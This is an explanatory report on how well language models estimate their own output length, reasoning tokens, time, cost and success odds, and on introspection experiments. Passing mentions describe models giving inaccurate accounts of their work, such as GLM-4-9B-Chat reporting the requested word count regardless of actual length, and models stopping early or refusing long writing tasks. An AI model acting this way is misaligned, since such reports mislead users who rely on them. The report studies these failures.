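# How accurately language models report their own operational facts and resource use

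## The quantities a model is asked about and how its answers are scored

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce a likely continuation of a given passage, which is enough for it to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Users also ask it about its own operation, including how long an answer will be, how many minutes a job will take, what the job will cost and how likely the result is to be correct. Software that runs a model unattended for hours needs the same figures to plan. The model usually gives a number, and anyone with the right records can check it against the provider's count of text for billing, the time measured by a clock or the results of software tests. Researchers have made a fair number of these comparisons, most of them on models that newer ones have since replaced.

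### Tokens, calls and harnesses

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and replaces each token with an integer that identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the rest of the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives the integers and produces new ones, one token at a time, and software turns these back into text. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced. Providers bill by the token and state a model's limits in tokens.

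Many models now write long stretches of reasoning before they answer. Users don't see these reasoning tokens in the answer but pay for them as output. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample usage log, the provider's record of what one request consumed. It lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them for reasoning, so at most 162 tokens, about a seventh of the output, reached the reader. Developers can ask a model to reason more or less through an effort setting sent with the request. The guide's version for GPT-6.2 Astra lists values from "none" to "max", though some models accept only a few of them.

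*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an application that accomplishes a task by repeatedly calling a language model and executing the actions the model requests. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the input, runs tools such as file reading or web search, and keeps the logs. In the paper's example, a user asks Codex to fix a TypeError, a common programming error, in a file named main.py. In the first call, the harness sends the request, its standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and the model replies with a command to print the file. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the earlier text and calls the model again. The model returns a correction to line 42. The harness applies it, adds a confirmation and calls the model a third time, and the model replies with a command to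 run the tests.

The model in this example keeps no memory of the job between calls. It has only the text that the harness sends, which grows with every step, so later calls cost more than earlier ones. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Tirmazi and colleagues count only the input towards it, while Bolin and Anthropic's *Context windows* count both input and output, as this report does. When the text nears the limit, the harness usually replaces the history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and continues from there.

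### Six quantities and where the information could come from

Output length is the size of an answer in words, characters or tokens. Reasoning tokens are a separate quantity because the reader of the answer cannot see them. Elapsed time is the wall-clock time from the request to the end of the response. Context use is the number of tokens currently in the context window, or the share of the window they fill. According to Anthropic, these tokens include instructions, tool descriptions, tool results, images, documents and whatever the model writes. Cost is the total price of the tokens, with each kind charged at its own rate. The chance of success is the probability that an answer is correct or that finished work passes its tests.

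Token counts alone don't determine how long a call takes or how much it costs, because both also depend on facts that appear nowhere in the text, such as speed and prices. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds over a provider's network connection and 20 seconds on a home computer's graphics card. Cost is simple to calculate from the token counts and a price list. Tirmazi and colleagues work through a call to Claude Fable 5 that reads 800,000 tokens and writes 100,000. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the call costs $8 for input and $5 for output. At about 65 output tokens a second, the writing takes about 26 minutes.

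The table lists the places where the information could be. Whether a model draws on any of them is a matter for experiment.

| Quantity | In the prompt | Learned in training | Internal activations | Only outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | Length requested; text written so far | Usual length of such answers | Traces of position and running counts | Exact count, with hidden formatting tokens |
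| Reasoning tokens | The task; reasoning still in the context | Usual amount for such problems | Traces of position and running counts | Provider's count; reasoning the software has removed |
| Elapsed time | Timestamps, if the harness adds them | How long people take over such work | Token position, but no clock | Hardware, server load, network and tool delays |
| Context use | The text itself; a usage display, if there is one | Window sizes of earlier models | Traces of position | Exact count; window size of a new model |
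| Money cost | A price list, if someone supplies it | Old prices | Token amounts only | Current prices; discounts for reused input |
| Chance of success | The task; test results so far | How hard such tasks tend to be | Possible signs of certainty | Hidden tests; the judge's standard |

Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token, are the most likely place to find privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use but an outsider with the same text cannot. A model doesn't need privileged access to report a quantity that is already in its prompt. For example, Anthropic's software inserts the number of tokens used and remaining into Claude Sonnet 5's context after each tool call, so the model can report its context use correctly just by reading those numbers. Claude Fable 5.1 and recent Opus models don't get this display.

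### Why tokens are hard to count from within

The token counts in the table can be hard for a model to report, even though tokens are exactly what it receives. The text does not show where one token ends and the next begins. The model receives one integer per token, and that integer does not spell out how many letters the token covers. The model also receives numerical information about the order of tokens, which helps it relate one token to another. But ordinary writing hardly ever states its own length in tokens, so training on it gives little practice in turning that information into a count.

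The alternative is to estimate the token count from the words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual rule for English that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so 750 words make roughly 1,000 tokens. The ratio varies by language, and even a capital letter or a leading space can change how a word is divided. It also varies by model. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.7 divides the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. A passage that used to make 1,000 tokens may now make 1,350, and a model that learned the old ratio from its training text will underestimate the count.

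Tokenization also makes letters harder for a model to count. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) tests this effect by presenting strings of letters with and without separators. An unbroken string enters the model in chunks of two to four letters, so the model has to recover the letters inside each chunk before it can count them. When commas or spaces separate the letters, each letter gets its own token.

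Models do some counting internally. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model's activations represent the number of characters in each token, the number so far in the line, the line width and the number of characters left. The model adds up token lengths to keep the running count, then compares it with the line width to detect when the end of the line is near. Each of these quantities lies along a curve in a small part of the model's activations. This is good evidence that a model can learn token lengths and keep a tally, but this tally covers only a single line and is used to place a line break. To correctly state the length of a ten-page answer, a model would need to keep a much longer count and have a way to put it into words.

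### The usage log as the true value

Researchers score a model's self-reported token use by comparing it with a reference count, normally from the usage log. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent's log, which records every exchange with the model and so gives totals for whole tasks as well as single calls. A counting tool can also measure input before the request is sent, though according to Anthropic's *Token counting* the result is an estimate that may differ slightly from actual use. There is no equivalent tool for output, and even a careful count of the visible answer is too low. Models such as GPT-5 also produce tokens that only mark off parts of the message, and OpenAI includes these in the reported total.

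Logs can be wrong too. In July 2026, developers in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-5.6* reported a request logged at 466,818 output tokens, although the same log listed only 21,064 reasoning tokens and the answer was a four-character chess move. The timing supported the smaller number: the larger would have required about 2,000 tokens a second for almost four minutes, while the reasoning counts implied 60 to 92 a second across the developer's calls. OpenAI staff escalated the report, and a later post mentions improvements by the Codex team without explaining the cause. An experiment on GPT-5.6 that relied on the total output field could have scored a good self-estimate as a gross underestimate.

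A subtler difficulty is that token use varies between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times with each of eight models and found that runs of the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, although the largest of the four was typically about double the smallest. They report averages over the four runs, and even an estimate that matches the average exactly will miss most individual runs.

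### Forecast, running estimate and recall

The same question can call for a forecast, a running estimate or a recall, depending on when in a job it is asked. Suppose the user in the TypeError example wants to know how many tokens the repair takes. A forecast comes before any work, when the model has the request and the tool descriptions but has not seen main.py. It cannot yet tell whether the fault is a misplaced variable or a problem that runs through ten files. A running estimate comes partway through, for instance after the correction to line 42 and before the tests, when the context holds the file and a record of the steps so far. A recall comes after the last test has passed, when all the tokens have been used and the answer is a matter of record.

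Garikaparthi used similar wording for the questions asked before and after a task. The forecast question was "How long will it take *you* to complete this task?" and the recall question was "How long did it take you to generate that response?" The unit for both answers was seconds, and the recall prompt included no timestamps.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) divides the total a task will consume, T, into the amount already used, S, and the amount remaining, R, so that T = S + R. Only R is uncertain. As S grows, an estimate of T scores better even if the estimate of R is poor. For example, if an agent has used 90,000 tokens out of an eventual 100,000 and estimates that 20,000 remain, its estimate of the total is only 10% too high, but its estimate of the remainder is twice the true figure. An agent deciding whether to continue needs the remainder. *TokenCast* also treats single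 calls separately from whole tasks, predicting how many tokens a call will use once before its output begins and again while the model is writing.

Questions that rely on recall should be the easiest to answer, but the evidence is sometimes no longer in the model's context. Compaction removes the original text, and reasoning may be removed sooner. By default, OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 do not receive their reasoning from earlier turns, and Anthropic's software strips it for Sonnet models before 4.6 and Opus models before 4.5. If a user later asks one of these models how much it reasoned, it has only its final answer to judge from. Newer models from both companies keep earlier reasoning in context by default, so recall results from older models may not apply to them.

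### Measures of error

In an invented example, five tasks use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 thousand tokens. One model estimates half the true value each time. Another estimates 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 thousand, which are the true values in the wrong order. For comparison, the last column shows a rule that always answers 3 thousand.

| | True use | Half of each | Scrambled | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A (thousand tokens) | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
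| Task B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Task C | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Task D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Task E | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bias (mean error) | | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 1.0 | −0.3 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean relative error | | 50% | 95% | 63% |
| Pairs in the right order | | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | none |

Bias is the average of estimate minus truth, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Many studies express it as a ratio instead, which gives the halved estimates a twofold bias. Correlation measures whether estimates rise and fall with the truth. Its numerator is the sum, across tasks, of the estimate's difference from the average estimate times the true value's difference from the average true value. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. The scrambled estimates give −3 / √(10 × 10) = −0.3. A correlation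 of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, though not necessarily the line where estimate equals truth.

Mean absolute error ignores the sign of each error before averaging, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. *Context Language Models* (2026) applies it to estimates of context size. Relative error divides each error by the true value and suits tasks of very different sizes, which is why *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) scores size estimates by median relative error. Choosing one measure over the other can reverse a comparison. The predictor that Ouyang and colleagues built from past runs of GPT-5.4 had a mean absolute error of 32,200 tokens on one set of tasks and 8,000 on another. But tasks averaged 771,200 tokens in the first set and 50,600 in the second, so the errors were 4.2% and 15.8% of average consumption. The relative error of an underestimate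 can't exceed 100%, while that of an overestimate has no upper limit.

Correlation and pairwise order matter when estimates are used to rank tasks. Someone who wants to start with the tasks that use the fewest tokens can rely completely on the halved estimates, while the scrambled ones order the tasks worse than chance. The size of the estimates matters when they are used to set limits. If the harness stops each task when it reaches its estimate, all five tasks stop midway under the halved estimates, while A, B and D finish under the scrambled ones. The scrambled estimates also give the right total for the whole batch, 15 thousand tokens, where the halved ones give 7.5 thousand. The halved estimates are still more useful, because no multiplier can correct the scrambled ones. A user who compares the halved estimates with a few past logs can double them and remove the error entirely, provided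 the factor stays the same from task to task.

Real results can show both faults. In Garikaparthi's experiment, GPT-5's forecasts of its own duration had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual durations and a median ratio of 6.11, meaning they were typically about six times too long. Dividing the forecasts by six would bring the median ratio close to 1, but a straight-line correction would still explain only about 30% of the variation between tasks (0.55 squared). Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had a median ratio of 0.78, which is much closer to 1, but its forecasts had no significant correlation with the actual durations.

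Ranking scores depend heavily on which pairs of tasks the researcher picks. Garikaparthi's models ordered randomly selected pairs almost perfectly, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 pairs that simple rules of thumb could not order, the same models scored between 46% and 58%, where chance is 50%. In the example, the constant answers have a lower mean absolute error than both models, even though they use no information about the individual task. Self-estimates therefore need to be compared with a simple baseline. Ouyang and colleagues do this by dividing their errors by those of a predictor that always answers with the median of past runs.

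### Ranges and probabilities

Because runs vary, a range often represents the uncertainty better than a single number, and a limit set at the top of the range is safer than one set in the middle. Interval coverage is the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the stated range, so 90% ranges should contain it about 90% of the time. For repeated GPT-5.4 runs, Ouyang and colleagues found that 90% ranges from the model's own forecasts contained 52.7% of outcomes, compared with 82.0% for ranges from their outside predictor. A model could achieve full coverage by always answering with a range from zero to a billion tokens, so researchers also report the width of the ranges, or use an interval score that adds to the width a penalty for each miss. The penalty increases with the distance between the truth and the range.

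Coverage is one form of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities or ranges and how often they prove right. For the chance of success, calibration means that about 70% of the tasks to which a model gives a 70% chance succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give likely successes higher probabilities than likely failures, however high or low the probabilities are overall. A common measure is the fraction of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher probability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

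If six of ten tasks will succeed, a model that gives each a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated overall but has no discrimination. A model that gives 95% to the six successes and 85% to the four failures discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident, with an average of 91%. If each attempt costs $7 and each success is worth $10, a user who trusts the calibrated model attempts nothing, because each attempt has an expected value of only $6. A user who trusts the overconfident model attempts every task and spends $70 for $60 of results. If that user has learned from past logs to accept only tasks rated above 90%, they spend $42 for the same $60.

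## When a correct answer counts as self-knowledge

An error score measures how close a model's estimate is to the truth, but not how the model arrived at it. Suppose a user asks a model how long its last answer was, and the model correctly replies that it was about 300 words. The model may have repeated a length the user had requested. It may have judged the length from the text, as any reader could. Or it may have used a tally in its activations, which no reader of the text can see.

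These routes fail under different conditions. A repeated figure is wrong if the model writes more or less than the user requested. A judgement from the text goes wrong when the text is misleading or the harness has removed part of it. A report based on an internal tally should change whenever the tally does. Only an internal source gives the user a reason to ask the model rather than another program that has the same text.

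### Facts that a model repeats

When a model states its name, version or knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training text ends), it is usually repeating a fact it was given. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) uses "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example of a true statement that probably involves no introspection, because the developer is likely to have put it in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data (selected examples used for further training). If neither source contains the name, the model has to guess from its general training text, which describes earlier models at length but contains hardly anything about the new one. A guess at the cutoff is also unreliable. People keep writing about any given month for years, so the training text contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff, and a model that judges by the amount of text will probably name too early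 a date.

Models can also misstate basic facts about their own design. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting explained below. The model usually replied that it had none, and in one typical answer it attributed the setting to "traditional language models".

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested whether models can report a fact of the same kind, the precision of their own weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Weights normally take 16 bits each, but developers often quantize them, meaning they round them to 8 or 4 bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The researchers asked four open models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their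 weights had. Even the original 16-bit models did not answer reliably, and the 8-bit versions answered much the same way. Some 4-bit versions answered differently, but the change varied so much with the rounding method that the researchers attribute it to general damage. Showing the models samples of their own writing didn't help.

The models' activations nevertheless contained this information. A probe, a small predictor trained on the activations, identified the precision almost perfectly from the last token of the prompt. A probe given only the generated text was right just under 40% of the time, when guessing would be right a third of the time. The models' answers made no use of the information in the activations, so finding a quantity with a probe doesn't establish that the model can report it.

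### Criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspection, which here means describing one's own internal state by way of that state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and does not pass through text the model has already written.
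- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before or while it answers, and does more than turn the state directly into words.

Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with an example in which a researcher stimulates a model's "love" neurons. When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" simply because that has become the most likely next word. It can do this without having registered the thought beforehand.

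In the 300-word example, the repeated figure is accurate but not grounded, because the model would have given it whatever the true length. The judgement based on the text is accurate and grounded, but it does not meet the internality criterion. A report based on the tally could meet the first three criteria, and a researcher could check this by altering the tally and asking the model again.

Under a rival definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example of a process that fails this test, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly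 say whether they have a fever, and their body temperature did cause the answer, but anyone else could have read the thermometer just as reliably.

The compute condition matters for forecasts. An outsider could learn how long an answer will be by running the model on the request and counting the tokens, but this takes as much compute as the job itself. To count as self-knowledge, a short forecast from the model only has to outperform other methods that use little compute. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition that ignores compute. An outsider must not be able to recover the quantity reliably from the input and output text alone.

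A report can satisfy internality without showing privileged access. For example, a model asked for a haiku may represent internally that its answer will be short and report this correctly before writing it, but anyone who knows what a haiku is could have made the same prediction.

### The sampling-temperature dispute

At each step a model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Temperature controls how random the choice is. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. With three candidate tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

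| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

At a low temperature, the software picks the highest-scoring token nearly every time, so the text is predictable. A high temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often, and the writing becomes odd. The software applies the temperature after the network has calculated the scores, so the network never receives the setting. The setting influences later steps only through the tokens already picked.

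Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal case of introspection because the temperature causally shaped the sentence from which the model inferred it. They contrast this with Gemini Pro 1.5's claim that it read a poem aloud several times while writing it, which most likely imitates what human writers say about their work. The temperature examples were meant to illustrate a definition, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often such answers are right.

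Song and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash could report their own temperature setting. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" when asked for a crazy sentence and "LOW" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting.

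Their second study used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three ways of judging the temperature. In self-reflection, a model wrote the sentence and judged its own temperature in the same response. In within-model prediction, the same model received the prompt and sentence in a fresh context and was told that a language model had written the sentence. In across-model prediction, a different model received the same material. None of the three methods was more accurate than chance, and self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction.

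This is good evidence that the correct answers in the elephant examples came from the style of the text. It is weaker evidence about privileged access in general, because an advantage is hard to detect when nobody beats chance. Temperature is also an unusually hard case, since the network doesn't receive it as an input. In principle, a model has access to one clue that an outsider lacks, the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its own sentence. If the software repeatedly picked tokens that the model had given a 1% probability, the temperature was probably high. Nothing in the results suggests that the four models used this clue.

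### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues did find an advantage after training models for the task. They asked a model about an answer it had not given, such as what the second character of its output would be if the prompt were "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should reply "u", without writing anything out first. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such examples about its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If everything useful were in the examples, the two models should predict the first model's behaviour about equally well.

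On new sets of questions, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about GPT-4o. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%.

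The models' advantage in predicting their own behavior had limits. Before the training, GPT-4o scored 32.6% when predicting itself, close to a rule that always gives the most common answer. Even after training, the models could not beat that rule when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating what it would write and then reading off the property. It can work out a single word this way before producing its first token, but not a whole review. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama itself (76.5% versus 74.5%) at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer.

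*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to this design. Two models that differ in training data or built-in tendencies may each predict their own outputs more easily without introspecting. Reversing the roles rules out one model being the better predictor, but not this explanation. The experiment with changed behaviour partly answers the objection, because the self-predictions changed with the behaviour even though the training included no examples of such predictions. Simulation would produce this result, and it would be good enough for someone who wants a forecast.

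### Reporting an injected concept

In experiments with Claude models, Lindsey controlled the models' internal state. To get the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something and correctly named the concept, and did so before the injected word had appeared in its own output. The timing matters for internality because the model could not have inferred the concept from its own text.

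Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. When the prompt did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and does not claim to have shown metacognitive representation directly. The colourful details in the successful answers, such as how the concept "felt", may be invented.

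Another experiment comes closer to asking a model about its past work. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended, so its account of its intention depended on earlier activations as well as on the text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) found much less evidence of self-knowledge in tests that changed the output of 19 models as they wrote. All 19 assigned lower probabilities to the text after the swap, yet almost none reported any tampering. The few that mentioned something odd blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

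Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the injection experiments meet the privileged-access condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. They add a second condition, close to Lindsey's fourth criterion, that the model must represent something about its own representations. A mechanism that simply responds to unusually large activations would detect injections without meeting this condition. To separate the two explanations, they added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the Claude pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, often labelled these trials as injections too. Even when given a separate option for prompt manipulation, the models couldn't distinguish it from injection.

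Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers have derived from its activations. For some of these labels, a simple classifier that had only the initial numerical codes of the input words did as well as the model or better. For other labels, Singh and colleagues shuffled the data before deriving them, which removed the labels' link with meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. A quantity computed from a model's internal states may therefore be predictable without access to those states.

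Small models have an additional problem with yes-or-no questions. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injecting a pattern into Llama 3.1 8B makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey's control questions make this an unlikely explanation for the Opus 4.1 result. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Opus 4.1 because outsiders have no access to its activations, so it is unknown whether the model would have confused prompts with injections. Newer Claude models have since replaced it.

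### How the reports arise

One response to these objections is to ask the model where an injection happened instead of whether it happened. A general sense that something is unusual, or a bias towards "yes", isn't enough to identify the position. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights a text with ten labelled positions. They injected a concept at one position or at none, and scored only the first token of the reply. The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are favourable because the researchers had kept the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions of the task. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama 3.1 8B named a position in 87% of trials with no injection.

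Zou and colleagues then traced the report to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. About 3% to 4% of the heads, in the middle layers, influenced whether the model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named, and when the researchers redirected those heads to another position, the model tended to name that one instead. This is causal evidence for grounding and internality in a narrow task. Zou and colleagues also answer the objection that such models merely detect anomalies. They argue that detecting an internal change is introspection under Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report is grounded and internal and involves more than a direct translation into words. Their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is thus partly over the definition of introspection.

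This ability is weaker evidence of others if the task is easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers also published versions from earlier in its training. The finished base model located the injection in 89.6% of trials, and a linear probe did so in 99.1%. Early in training, the probe was already at 98.3%, while the model's answers were at chance. Even in a network with random weights, a probe found the right sentence 37% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is very easy to detect, so a model may learn to report it without being able to report anything subtler. The finished model's accuracy also depended on the set-up, falling to 37.7% when the researchers injected the pattern a few layers later.

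A model's report can also match an internal state accurately without being caused by it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned models to report how active one of their own neurons was. The reports correlated strongly with the true values on ordinary text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, many of the reports no longer followed it, especially for neurons in the later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompany it, a shortcut the researchers call causal bypass. Training on overwritten values reduced this shortcut considerably.

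Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't require checking the report. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences and later asked it to state those preferences. Early in training, its choices were already good, but its statements matched them poorly (a correlation of 0.25). Later the correlation reached 0.83, although they had never trained it on such statements. In further models built on the later version, the parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped much more than in those built on the early one. Resource reports rarely need such an indirect check, because researchers can check their accuracy against a log. But a log doesn't show whether the model used its own state or a correlated clue.

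### A test for resource reports

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. It has to be tested separately for each quantity, and for some quantities there is little privileged access to find. Anyone with the text and the right tokenizer can easily count the tokens of a finished answer or a full context exactly, so the model can't do better. Elapsed time and monetary cost depend on hardware and prices outside the model. An advantage is more plausible for forecasts, because the model may already have some plan of what it will write, and for the chance of success, because its activations may contain signs of certainty.

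The practical test for self-knowledge is whether the model's report is more accurate than an outside predictor's when both have the same information, including past records as well as the text. In the comparison described earlier, Ouyang and colleagues' predictor gave far better ranges than GPT-5.4 did when forecasting for itself, but the predictor had learned from past runs. Its lead shows that records are useful, but doesn't establish whether the model had private information that it failed to use.

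Reversing the two models' roles, as Binder did, helps separate self-knowledge from general forecasting skill. Suppose model A's forecasts of its own token use are off by 30% on average, and model B's forecasts of A's use are off by 45%. If A also forecasts B's use better than B does, A may simply be the better forecaster. If B forecasts its own use better than A does, then each model predicts itself better than the other model can, and privileged access becomes a serious explanation, subject to the objection about differences between models.

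The timing of a report affects what the result means. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) separates reports that a model makes before producing any output from reports it makes after finishing a task. In one version of the later reports, it removes the task and the answer from the context. Doing the same when asking a model how much it reasoned, for example, would show whether anything beyond the visible text supports the reply. Overwriting a value, as Tang and colleagues did, would also show whether the report depends on the quantity itself or on something that usually accompanies it.

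A model that fails the test may still hold the information but express it badly, as with the quantized models. *Don't Ask* (2026) notes that numbers are an unreliable way for models to express self-knowledge. A report that is only as accurate as an outside predictor's can also be useful when no such predictor is available. Binder and colleagues used an easier test for response length, one of the quantities in this report. Even after training on their own behaviour, their models predicted it no better than always giving the most common answer would.

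## Output length

Measuring the length of an existing text, writing a text of a requested length, and forecasting the length of an answer not yet written are different abilities. Measuring only requires counting. Writing to a requested length also requires keeping a running count and ending at the right point. When forecasting, a model has no text to count, so it has to rely on the request or on something it already represents about its answer. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a model may write roughly 500 words on request because texts described as 500 words long in its training data were about that length, and still be unable to count the words it wrote.

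### Measuring a finished text

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B) to summarise US government reports in a randomly chosen number of tokens between 100 and 400. They collected 1,000 summaries, gave each one back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. For all three models, the mean absolute error grew with the length of the summary, whether the unit was tokens, words or sentences. Some growth is expected, since a constant 10% error is 10 tokens on a 100-token text and 40 on a 400-token text.

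The summary came back as an ordinary piece of text, so this experiment tests counting and not self-knowledge.

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a test closer to recall, in which each model had to add a word count to the end of the text it had just written. In the examples shown, models given a short limit wrote too much and reported fewer words than they had written, while models given a long limit wrote too little and reported more. Both errors moved the reported count towards the requested length. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the requested number even when its text had a different length. This is the same error as in the 300-word example, and a user who only compares the report with the request will not notice it.

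### Writing to a requested length

The main part of *LIFEBench* measures how well 26 models follow length instructions. It combines 360 tasks with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of limit (exactly, at most and at least). For exact limits, the score depends on the relative deviation d, which is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. A text that is too short scores 100 × exp(5d), and one that is too long scores 100 × exp(−2d). For example, a text 10% too short gets 61 points and one 10% too long gets 82. Texts that are too long lose fewer points because a user can cut them.

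OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score for exact limits, 75.4, while 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40. Low scores came from shortcuts as well as miscounting. At 8,192 words, models took a shortcut, such as stopping early or refusing the task, in more than 10% of answers on average. Reasoning models had the advantage of being able to count before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words and revised it, which helped somewhat with short texts but failed with long ones.

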